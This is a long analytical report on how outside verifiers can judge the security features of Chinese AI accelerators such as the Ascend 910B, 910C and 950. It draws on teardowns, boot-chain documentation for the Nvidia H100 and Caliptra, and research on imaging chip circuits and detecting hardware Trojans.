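# Assessing the Security of Chinese AI Accelerators from Teardowns and Sparse Documentation

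## What a verifier needs to know about an AI chip's security

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that train and run machine-learning models. Besides its arithmetic units, it contains small control processors that run their own software, called firmware. Whoever controls the firmware controls most of what the chip does. An accelerator's security features protect the firmware and allow the chip to be identified. They consist of circuits that check the firmware before it runs, keys that the manufacturer stores in the silicon, and a way to report to a remote party which chip it is and what it is running.

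Nvidia, the American market leader, has described a fair part of the security machinery in its recent products. Chinese firms now ship hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but outsiders know much less about the security of these chips. They rely on teardowns (taking a product apart to identify its components, their makers and the manufacturing process), the firmware and drivers that vendors distribute, manuals, and company filings. This evidence matters most to a verifier, a party that must decide whether to believe what a chip or its owner reports about the chip. The verifier could be an inspection body or a foreign government.

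### The chips

Huawei's Ascend line is the largest. The original Ascend 910 came out in 2019, and a redesign, the 910B, reached Chinese customers by 2023. The 910C puts two dies (pieces of processed silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each into one package, and a teardown traced them to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, describes two variants, the 950PR and the 950DT, which share a compute die but differ in memory. A circuit found on the 950PR's compute die should therefore also be on the 950DT's. Applying a finding about the 910C to the 950 would require fresh evidence.

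All of these chips will be in use together for years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, of which 750,000 are 950PRs, 430,000 are 910Cs and the rest 950DTs. Huawei claimed in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" (tightly linked clusters) of 910Cs, and that the 950 version was in large-scale commercial use (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026).

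Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, sells accelerators under the name MLU, for machine learning unit. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) reported an expectation that the two companies would dominate the country's AI server market. But shipment figures for the first half of the year from the market-research firm IDC, cited in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), gave Cambricon only 5 percent, behind Nvidia with 34, Huawei with 28 and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7, and ahead of Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3. Huawei executive Eric Xu disputed Nvidia's lead, saying that by the company's own data Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, though he granted that Nvidia's share is hard to count (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, relaying The Register).

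Four startups also matter here. Moore Threads, founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's China business, makes general-purpose graphics processors (GPUs). Biren, founded in 2019, and MetaX, founded in 2020 by former AMD engineers, make GPUs for data centres. Enflame, founded in 2018 and backed by Tencent, makes specialised AI chips. The Standard gave no market shares for them, but its totals limit how many chips they could have shipped. Suppliers shipped 991,000 GPUs in China in the half-year. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, so if all of them were GPUs, every other supplier together shipped about 313,000. In the non-GPU segment, which presumably includes Enflame, four larger firms held 95 percent of 1.016 million units, leaving about 51,000 for everyone else.

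### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia's H100 is the best worked example because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced its start-up on real hardware. Where Nvidia keeps a step closed, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* can help, because it is a published specification for a boot ROM, the code that a manufacturer fixes in a chip and that runs first at power-on. Neither source is evidence about any Chinese chip, but together they give an analyst a list of parts to look for in an Ascend or an MLU.

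**Boot ROM.** The H100 has a dedicated security processor that starts from boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host computer. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this processor finishes its start-up checks before the driver (the host software that communicates with the accelerator) loads. The boot ROM and the hardware around it form the root of trust, on which every later check depends. If the first code were in rewritable memory, anyone able to write to that memory could replace the checks as well as the code they check. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary with this ability, since whoever runs the host can flash a GPU's firmware.

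**Key hash in eFuses.** The ROM needs a trusted value to check firmware keys against. In Caliptra, the manufacturer writes a 384-bit hash into eFuses, on-chip bits that can be written only once. Each firmware package carries public keys and a list of the hashes of keys that the vendor has approved. The ROM hashes that list, compares the result with the fuses, and stops the boot if they differ. Without the fused value, an attacker could pass the signature check by signing altered firmware with his own key and including the matching public key in the package. Descriptions of real chips often omit what the key is checked against. In the Linux kernel documentation, the driver sends the security processor a public key, a hash and a signature together with the firmware's address, but the documentation doesn't specify what the processor compares the key with. The H100 presumably holds a stored value,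 but the text doesn't confirm this.

**Signature check.** Secure boot is a start-up process that refuses firmware lacking a valid signature. Without it, the chip runs whatever the owner loads. Caliptra's vendor signs only a small header, which contains the hash of a table of contents. The table contains the hash of each firmware image, so changing one byte of any image makes the check fail. Each stage checks the next before handing over control. On the H100, for example, the security processor verifies a small loader, and the loader verifies the firmware that manages the GPU.

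Two smaller mechanisms serve the same purpose. Caliptra compares a version number in the firmware with one in the fuses, which keeps an attacker from loading an old, validly signed release with a known vulnerability. A single fuse bit turns this comparison off. Caliptra also controls the debug port, through which engineers can inspect and alter a chip's internal state. A chip with an open debug port may therefore pass every signature check and still be under someone else's control. In its production state, a chip answers a debug request with its device identifier and a random number, and opens the port only if it receives an authorised reply.

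**Measurement.** Measured boot is a start-up process that records a hash of each piece of firmware before that piece takes control, so that the chip can report it later. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes it from secure boot, which halts when a check fails, while measured boot only keeps a record. Measured boot alone does not stop malicious firmware from gaining control, as *TPMSpy* (2026) states, but it leaves evidence that a remote party can examine afterwards. With secure boot alone, a remote party cannot tell which approved firmware version the chip is running. If a vendor signs two versions, one of which undercounts the work the chip has done, secure boot accepts either one. According to ACM Queue, the H100 does both secure and measured boot.

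**Device key.** A hash is of little use unless the verifier knows which chip produced it. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret into each H100's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. At start-up, the GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs reports. If a whole batch shared one key, one genuine chip could sign reports for absent ones, and extracting the key from one unit would compromise them all. A factory that generated the secrets on its own computers could also keep copies and use them to sign reports with no chip present. Caliptra's ROM instead takes a 512-bit seed from the chip's own random number generator and writes it to the fuses itself.

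Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. In the general procedure described in *BOLT* (2025), the verifier sends a random challenge, and the chip signs a report containing its device identifier, its firmware hashes and the challenge. Without the challenge, the owner could record one good report and keep replaying it while the chip runs other firmware.

Gu and colleagues closely traced how a verifier checks the GPU. The checking software collects a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, then requests the report and verifies its signature. Finally, it downloads files of reference values for the installed driver and firmware and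 compares them with the report, which has room for 64 measurements. One mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. Without reference values, the verifier could confirm that the hashes were authentic but could not tell what software they represented.

The certificates, revocation responses and reference values all come from Nvidia. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls such mechanisms strong but notes that they require trust in the vendor's key hierarchy and do not show where the machine physically is.

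### Five separate questions

An analyst who wants to know whether a given chip could take part in this sequence has to answer five questions about each feature:

1. Is the feature present in the silicon?
2. Is it switched on?
3. Is it soundly built, so that it does what its designers intended?
4. Who holds its keys?
5. Is it the same in every unit?

Answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. For example, a chip can contain a secure boot circuit that nobody has switched on. The best-studied case is AMD's Platform Secure Boot, a feature of its PC and server processors that protects the first firmware a computer runs. IOActive (2023), a security consultancy, found that the processor enforces it only if the computer maker has built the firmware for it and configured the relevant fuses. IOActive (2024) later documented that one field in the fuse register enables the feature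 and another permanently locks the customer's key. *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (Okupski, 2024) reports that several major vendors got this configuration wrong. Of two processors with the same circuits, one may therefore reject altered firmware while the other runs it.

The same feature shows why a verifier needs to ask separately who holds the signing keys and whether all units of a model are configured alike. AMD designed the circuit, but the server maker sets the fuses that tie a processor to the server maker's signing key, according to an AMD statement reprinted by ServeTheHome, a server-hardware site. Knowing who made the chip is therefore not enough to determine who can sign for it. Some server makers used the feature and others did not, so a processor's model number did not show what that unit would accept.

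Soundness is harder to see from outside, because a feature can be present, be reported as enabled, and do nothing. PC Gamer's *Most MSI motherboards will allow any code to run* recounts how the researcher Dawid Potocki found that his MSI motherboard accepted every operating-system image he gave it, even with Secure Boot enabled, and then found the same fault in nearly 300 other MSI models. The fault was in PC motherboards, not an accelerator, but an accelerator's status fields could mislead in the same way. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field in Nvidia's attestation results for whether secure boot is enabled, and its value is only as reliable as the firmware behind it.

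Whether a chip's security feature is switched on can change with time. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, but the software for its confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data on its way to the GPU and relies on attestation, arrived only in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems. The version history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) shows that Nvidia labelled that release early access and made the mode generally available in February 2024. An analyst who understood the silicon perfectly in early 2023 would have found hardware for a mode that no customer could yet use.

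### Why outsiders infer, and who uses the result

A chip's boot ROM and fuses sit inside the package, and vendors have commercial reasons to say little about them. Even with Nvidia's white papers, patents and open-source kernel driver, and a server with eight H100s to work on, Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the H100's design by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. Their sources disagreed even on which of two internal processors produces the attestation report. When they read through the GPU's 16-megabyte register space with confidential computing on, 1,042 fields still returned non-zero values, and no public document explained what most of the registers do.

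Xu has said that Huawei is putting Chinese customers first and ships to only a limited number abroad, so a foreign analyst may have only one second-hand Ascend, or photographs of someone else's. The analyst has to infer the rest from documents and software that Huawei chose to release.

How much inference is acceptable depends on who is assessing the chip. An export-control analyst mostly wants to know who manufactured it, with which components, and in what numbers. The analyst can answer the first two questions by examining a few units, needs no cooperation from anyone in China, and hardly needs to consider the chip's keys.

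A buyer has the chips in hand, can test them, and can put demands into a contract. The buyer's adversary is a thief, a dishonest data-centre operator or an intruder. Buyers usually have to trust the vendor anyway, so they may accept vendor-held keys. Nvidia designed its scheme for this situation, in which the host's operator is an adversary and Nvidia is trusted. Gu and colleagues note that the scheme does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its wiring, because they are considered too difficult and too likely to destroy the chip.

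A verifier of an international agreement on AI can't make those assumptions. The chip's owner is the party under inspection, has the hardware for years, and could ruin some units while learning how to tamper with the rest. The vendor may answer to the same government as the owner, so the other questions depend on who holds the chip's keys. Even a sound chip with a unique key produces a worthless report if someone with an interest in the outcome can issue certificates for keys that were never in a chip. Uniformity matters just as much. An export-control analyst can generalise from a single 910C to the product, but a verifier would have to know that the unit on the bench has the same fuses and firmware as the hundreds of thousands that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 alone, and the other side may have chosen that unit.

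## What teardowns of Chinese AI chips have found

Researchers can tear down a chip without the vendor's help, as long as they have a unit. Teardowns have produced the firmest public facts about Huawei's accelerators, mostly through TechInsights, an Ottawa research firm that sells its analyses to subscribers. The main value of these facts to a verifier is indirect, since they help show whether all the chips sold under one name are the same chip.

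### How a laboratory identifies a chip's maker

TechInsights began its study of the Ascend 910B by buying an Atlas 300T A2, an accelerator card that Huawei builds around the chip, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Before cutting into the package, the laboratory photographs it and the card, then X-rays the package to see how many dies it holds and where they lie. Computed tomography, which combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional one, can also yield measurements. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. One phone's memory package carried the mark of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, and the die size that the team inferred from tomography was consistent with the known storage density of a CXMT process.

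Next the laboratory opens the package and reads the codes on the die, which often differ from those on the package. For example, TechInsights found a die called SY4_Q009 inside a package called P4N529D0000 when it took apart the P800, an accelerator from Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin (*Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis*, 2026). The designer chooses these codes, so they are poor evidence of who manufactured the die.

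The transistors, which sit at the bottom of the die beneath many layers of metal wiring, provide better evidence. Technicians remove the layers one at a time and photograph what each one covers. TechInsights' *Moore Threads Chunxiao GPU TSMC N7 FinFET HKMG CMOS Process*, a report on a Moore Threads chip, includes electron-microscope images, taken at several depths, of the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current), the gates that switch the current, the contacts, and the finest wiring. The report also gives measurements of the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. All of these images show the die from directly above. To measure the height and shape of a fin, the laboratory cuts a thin slice through the die and examines it from the side.

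These dimensions depend on the foundry (the company that manufactures the chip) and the generation of its process, so the laboratory compares them with those of a chip of known origin. SemiAnalysis compared the Kirin 9030 from SMIC, China's leading foundry, with a MediaTek phone chip from TSMC. The processes used for the two chips, SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6, have about the same transistor density.

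| Feature measured | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance between neighbouring fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Height of a fin divided by its width | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Gate contact directly above the transistor's active area | yes | no |

Gate spacing alone would not distinguish the two chips, but the other measurements in the table together do. Ahmad and Wagner caution that they measured the fins from a handful of cuts and that the absolute numbers are approximate. TechInsights had already assigned the Kirin 9030 to N+3 in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on what it called structural and dimensional analysis. The agreement between the two laboratories gives some reassurance about the method, although SemiAnalysis published six months after TechInsights and so knew the expected answer.

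A teardown destroys the chip, so anyone who also wants to test how the same model behaves when powered on needs another unit and has to assume that the two are alike.

### The Ascend 910, 910B and 910C

It was no mystery who made the original Ascend 910, because Huawei could still order from TSMC when the chip came out. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identified TSMC's N7+ process, an improved version of its 7-nanometre technology, in a processor from an Atlas 300T card. A TechInsights product profile lists the compute die at 456 square millimetres and a separate input/output die, called Nimbus, at 168. The profile describes Nimbus only as "likely" to use an older 12 or 16 nm process, so the foundry evidence for the 910 concerns the compute die.

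The 910B caused a political row. US sanctions had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020, and observers assumed that SMIC made the chip. In October 2024 Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC-made 910B inside. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources because TechInsights' report was not public, and TechInsights declined to comment. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the American rules took effect and had "never launched the 910B chip".

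TechInsights has since publicly confirmed part of this. In a short statement in August 2025, it said it had analysed a 910B's package and die the year before, but it did not name the manufacturer (TechInsights, 2025).

When the story broke, heise online set out three plausible explanations. Huawei might have been using dies it had stockpiled before the sanctions. TSMC might still have been making them, directly or through a third party. Or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's process so closely that a laboratory could not tell the two apart, which would have undermined the whole teardown method. Both heise online and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* doubted that Huawei could have ordered such a chip through an intermediary without TSMC recognising it.

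SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025, in a passage quoted by TechPowerUp, that Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies that ended up with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Other analysts put the figure at nearly 3 million, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

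A 910C uses two of these dies, so the estimates imply 1 million to 1.5 million 910Cs if Huawei used every die that way. Industry sources told CSIS that only about three-quarters of 910Cs survived packaging, which would cut the range to roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million. Teardowns can't show which estimate is right because they identify who made a die, not how many were made.

TechInsights obtained the 910C itself in 2025 and announced on 25 August that it had finished its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results. TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the compute dies. It also found older-generation high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory dies that sit beside the compute die) from Samsung and SK Hynix. The two companies' memory was presumably in different units, since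 chipmakers don't normally mix two makers' stacks in one package.

TSMC responded to the 910C finding by saying that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. If so, the 910C is largely two 910B dies in one package, and what an analyst learns about the circuits of a TSMC-made 910B should also apply to a TSMC-made 910C.

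### The photographs that pointed to SMIC

A competing account of the 910B relied on die photographs of the 910 and 910B published by someone who posts as Kurnalsalts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared the two chips. The 910's compute die measures 14.6 by 31.25 millimetres and holds 32 of Huawei's DaVinci cores, which do the matrix arithmetic. The 910B's measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 665.61 square millimetres, and appears to hold 25 cores of a newer type. The article reported a common belief that the 910B is made on SMIC's N+1 process, but cited no measurement to support it.

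A photograph of this kind is good evidence of a die's size and layout, but a light microscope can't resolve the features, a few tens of nanometres wide, that distinguish one foundry's 7 nm process from another's. The attribution to SMIC therefore rested on the reasonable assumption that a sanctioned company would use a domestic foundry. It was also inconsistent. Tom's Hardware named SMIC's N+1 process in this article, but its October 2024 story relayed reports that SMIC had used its second-generation 7 nm process.

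The 910B's die is 46 percent larger than the 910's, although it has fewer cores. Tom's Hardware thought that SMIC's process probably packed transistors less densely, and considered it unlikely that Huawei had enlarged the cores so much. But if TSMC made the die, most of the extra area probably does come from design changes. Die area per core rose from about 14 square millimetres to about 27. A redesign on this scale would also help explain how the order got past TSMC. heise online had argued that TSMC would recognise the chip unless Huawei had extensively redeveloped it.

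Tom's Hardware later tried to reconcile the two accounts in its article on the CSIS estimate. It proposed that TSMC had unknowingly made the old 910 die for Huawei's intermediaries while SMIC made the 910B and 910C, and it said the 910C had only one compute die. The 910C teardowns contradict this. TechInsights attributed the 910C's dies to TSMC, and Epoch AI gives the chip two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, much too large to be the old 910 die.

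The size also almost exactly matches that of the die Kurnalsalts photographed. Porting the chip to SMIC would have required a new layout, which would be unlikely to have the same area, so Kurnalsalts probably photographed a TSMC die. But the match would be weak evidence for this if Epoch AI's figure is based on the same photographs.

TechInsights' finding is the stronger one because it came from a physical examination of the die, and later work on several 910Cs supports it. But it shows only that TSMC made some 910Bs.

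### One product name, different hardware

It is still unclear whether SMIC made other Ascend dies. SemiAnalysis wrote that "the vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs used TSMC dies, so a minority may have used dies from elsewhere. It also said that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired samples of both chips, and that "every single one" contained TSMC dies, but it did not give the number of samples. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relayed a report that both TSMC and SMIC supplied dies for the 910C. None of these accounts describes a teardown of a SMIC-made Ascend die.

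If SMIC also made the 910B, Huawei's engineers would have had to lay out the chip again, because each foundry has its own rules for how small and how close together features can be. The arithmetic cores would presumably work alike, but the boot ROM might differ, since its contents are often part of the die's physical pattern and a new layout is a good opportunity to change them. An analyst who had read the ROM in a TSMC-made 910B would then not know what code a SMIC-made one starts from, and the two cards might look the same from outside.

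Smaller variations under one name are easier to document. In October 2026, Shan and Patel (2026) reported in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the Ascend 950PR and 950DT have many variants, with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights. They suspect that some are virtual or exist only for testing. The chips vary because only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sorts them into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute dies. The 910B likewise came as 910B1, 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4.

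These variants probably share a die, but they may still differ in ways that matter to a verifier. Chipmakers commonly disable faulty cores by writing eFuses, so units with different core counts are likely to have different fuse settings. This means that Huawei routinely configures units of one product differently, though it doesn't imply that their security settings differ.

SemiAnalysis found memory chips from both CXMT and Samsung in Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max phones with the same 16 gigabytes of memory. The choice of memory maker probably doesn't affect the security circuits on a processor's die, but Huawei evidently changes parts without changing the product's name.

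A single teardown is thus good evidence that a certain kind of unit exists, but weak evidence that there is no other kind. One 910B with a TSMC die was enough to show export-control officials that something had gone wrong, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei's intermediaries. A verifier would need evidence that no other kind of unit exists. The samples that reach foreign laboratories are also units that somebody was willing to sell outside the usual channels, not a random sample of Huawei's output, and a handful of them could easily miss a minority version.

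### The Ascend 950, Cambricon and the others

No public teardown of the Ascend 950 seems to exist as of late 2026, although Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter. Epoch AI's account of the package draws partly on a "purported image" that shows two compute dies in the centre, with what look like input/output dies on either side. The memory sits too far away to be conventional high-bandwidth memory, so Epoch AI infers that it is closer to the cheaper kind used in phones and laptops. Shan and Patel list their 950PR as having 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei's management tool also uses that label. Opening one package and reading the markings on the memory would show which kind it is.

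The evidence for SMIC's role in the 950 has the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* states that SMIC makes the 950PR on its N+3 process, and Epoch AI agrees, but neither cites a laboratory. TechInsights, which had studied N+3 in the phone chip, doubted that the process would suit accelerators at all. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that SMIC's limited equipment and the newness of the process would mean few working chips per wafer at data-centre sizes. The 950's smaller dies reduce this problem because each is less likely to contain a defect. The attribution to SMIC is plausible, but it is currently about as well established as the attribution of the 910B to SMIC was before October 2024.

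Software can recover some of what a teardown would show. Shan and Patel ran a program separately on every core of a 950PR that followed a chain of addresses through 128 megabytes of memory and timed each read. The timing patterns divided the cores into two groups, which matched the chip's two dies. They then found which cores shared resources by running work on one core and checking whether it slowed another. The method left the chip intact and needed no laboratory. It can't identify a foundry, and Shan and Patel note that the physical positions in their diagram are only schematic.

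Cambricon's chips appear to have had no public teardown either, so market reports about how they are made have not been checked this way. TrendForce reports that the company's Siyuan 290, launched in 2021, was made on TSMC's 7 nm process, and that its more recent production plans depend on scarce capacity at SMIC.

TechInsights removed the Chunxiao processor from an MTT S80, a graphics card that the startup Moore Threads began selling in late 2022, and identified the manufacturing process as TSMC's N7. This finding would apply to the company's data-centre accelerators only where they use the same die.

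Baidu's accelerators have had more attention. Samsung made the first on a 14 nm process, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun I SoC Digital Floorplan Analysis*. That chip's processor and two stacks of high-bandwidth memory were joined on a shared piece of silicon, while the second generation was a single die mounted directly on a board. Because the packaging changed between these two generations, a teardown of one Baidu chip may not describe the next. The May 2026 summary of the P800, the third generation, gives the die's code and arithmetic speed but names no foundry.

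### What the reports leave out about security

The public summaries of these teardowns do not mention security features such as a boot ROM, an eFuse array or a security processor. For the Ascend 910, TechInsights advertises analysis of the manufacturing process, wiring stack, memory cell type and manufacturing cost. For the 910B it lists analyses of the packaging and the die, and for the 910C "initial technical analyses of its components".

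An analyst can learn very little from this about whether Huawei built those features. The full reports may cover more than their summaries, and the people who buy them mostly want to know about cost, process and performance. Security circuits are also easy to miss at the scale of a floorplan analysis. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis*, which covers an earlier Huawei phone chip, gives the total areas of logic, memory, input/output and analog circuits. A security processor would be counted in the logic total. One that took up a square millimetre would be about 0.15 percent of the 910B's compute die. Finding it would require imaging the individual circuits, which takes longer and costs more.

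Even a large, obvious block that matters to security may not have been examined for that purpose. The TechInsights profile of the Ascend 910 notes that its compute die includes 16 Arm-compatible processor cores, enough to run a full operating system without a host computer. A verifier would need to know how those cores start up and who can load software onto them, but the profile covers only their number and cache because it was written to compare the chip with Nvidia's products.

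TSMC may have design files that a teardown laboratory doesn't. To manufacture the 910B's dies, it must have received their layout, which foundries use to make the masks that pattern the silicon. If TSMC kept the files, they should show the chip's circuits and any boot ROM fixed in the masks. A government with TSMC's cooperation could study both without a microscope. The files would not include the fuse settings, which are programmed after manufacture, or cover any dies made by SMIC.

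### Obtaining samples and reports

Taking apart Chinese accelerators is now politically risky. On 9 October 2025, six days after the 910C results were reported in the press, China's Ministry of Commerce added TechInsights to its unreliable entity list. The listing bars the firm from doing business with organisations or individuals in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) described the move as a signal that Beijing meant to protect its chipmakers.

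TechInsights has continued its work since the listing. It published its analysis of the Kirin 9030, taken from a newly released phone, that December, and its P800 report followed in May 2026. But these reports don't show whether it can still obtain new accelerators. Phones are easy to carry out of China, while most Ascend cards go straight into Chinese data centres, and TechInsights may have bought its P800 before the ban. Resellers who know that the buyer is on a government list also have a new reason to refuse or to charge much more.

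US export controls may also apply to teardowns. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance warning that the use of Ascend chips could violate its export controls. Buying a card to destroy it is very different from training a model on it, but before ordering one, a laboratory would have to check whether the guidance, including any later revision, expressly exempts destructive testing.

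TechInsights now has a competitor. SemiAnalysis revealed its own teardown laboratory in June 2026 with its Kirin 9030 report. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that the laboratory is in Hillsboro, Oregon. Each laboratory's findings can now be checked against the other's, as happened with the N+3 process. For accelerators, the second set of findings may stay private, because Ahmad and Wagner write that SemiAnalysis will regularly release free teardowns while focusing on data-centre hardware for its major clients.

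Most of TechInsights' evidence is private. It released the 910C analyses to early-access subscribers, and TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* directs everyone else to its sales staff. A government could pay for access, so the paywall is a smaller obstacle to an official verifier than to an academic or a journalist, but it limits what either side in a dispute could show the other or the public. For the 910B, the public has a conclusion about "at least one" accelerator, but not the micrographs behind it, the number of units examined, or the seller's identity.

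## What imaging a chip's circuits can reveal about its security

An analyst has to examine individual circuits to find out whether an Ascend contains a boot ROM or a security processor. The work starts like an ordinary teardown but covers every layer of the die, and it produces a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. No netlist of a Chinese accelerator seems to be public, so the evidence on how well the method works comes from other chips, most of them smaller and older.

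### From images to a netlist

*Circuit Tracing on Integrated Circuit Using FIB Passive Voltage Contrast Effect* (Krechmer, Sorkin and colleagues, 2015) outlines the usual procedure. Technicians photograph each layer as they expose it with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface. Software stitches the pictures into one mosaic per layer, recognises the shapes, and converts them to the file format designers use to send layouts to a foundry. ASM International, a materials-engineering society, describes a more automated version in which a machine alternates between milling away material with an ion beam and imaging what lies underneath.

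The next step is to recognise the gates. Designers build logic from a foundry's library of standard cells, typically a few hundred types, so an analyst can identify each type once and use software to find the copies. Vias, the small vertical plugs that connect one layer to the next, help because their arrangement usually differs between cell types. Tracing the wires between the cells then gives the netlist.

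A netlist recovered this way has no labels. Huawei's engineers presumably gave the signal that enables secure boot a readable name, but the analyst sees only a numbered wire among hundreds of millions. Analysts usually start from something recognisable, such as a memory block or an external pin, and follow the wires, or they search for patterns that a known algorithm would produce.

Designers can also deliberately make the netlist harder to recover. Shakya, Shen and colleagues (2019) describe camouflaged gates, whose function depends on details such as dummy contacts or doping (the impurities that make silicon conduct). Images of such a gate are consistent with several functions, so the recovered netlist has unknowns at those gates. There is no public evidence on whether Huawei uses them.

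### What the security circuits look like

Memory is the easiest part of a chip to find in an image. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) includes infrared pictures of several chips in which memories stand out as regular rectangles, while ordinary logic appears as a texture with no visible boundaries.

A boot ROM is a small memory block that often stores its bits as contacts that are either present or missing. An accelerator may have several ROMs, so finding one shows only that something on the chip starts from fixed code. Reading the bits would be much more useful, because the code would show whether the chip checks a signature, which fuse turns the check off, and whether the programmers made mistakes. To read the code, the analyst also needs the surrounding netlist, because the processor may read the bits in a different order from their layout on the die, and some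 chips scramble the contents.

An eFuse array is also a regular block. Each bit is typically a narrow link next to a transistor large enough to supply the current that breaks it, and a broken link may be visible under an electron microscope. Some write-once memories instead store a bit by puncturing a very thin insulating layer, which leaves much less to see. If the analyst can read the fuses and knows from the ROM what each one means, they can tell whether secure boot is switched on in that unit, though a second unit might have different fuses. They can also compare the stored key hash with a hash of the public key in a firmware package. A match would show which key the chip accepts, but not who holds the matching private key.

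A cryptographic engine is built from the same standard cells as the logic around it, so it has no distinctive outline. In *Finding the AES Bits in the Haystack*, Kison, Frinken and Paar located the engine for AES, a common encryption algorithm, in a small microcontroller. They used voltage contrast, which makes wires at different voltages look brighter or darker under an electron microscope, and could then find the wires that carry individual AES bits. The search would take much longer on a chip the size of an Ascend, and finding an engine would show only that the chip has one. The engine may encrypt network traffic or stored data and have nothing to do with checking firmware.

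Many random-number generators use a ring of inverters, or a loop of two gates that settles unpredictably into one of two states. An analyst can search a netlist for these loops. Finding one shows that the chip could create its own device key, as Caliptra's ROM does, but not that the numbers the circuit generates are random.

### Finding altered circuits

Most of the measured evidence on inspection by image comes from research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested detection on four real chips from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. For each chip, the red team made ten changes at random positions in the design file, which produced the same mismatch between file and silicon as altering the chip would. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the file now showed filler (a cell that only occupies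 a gap), and in six it had a different logic cell from the one in the file. The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, and compared every cell with the file, looking for forty changes among 3.4 million cells across the four chips.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a new method. The table gives both results.

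| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
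| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
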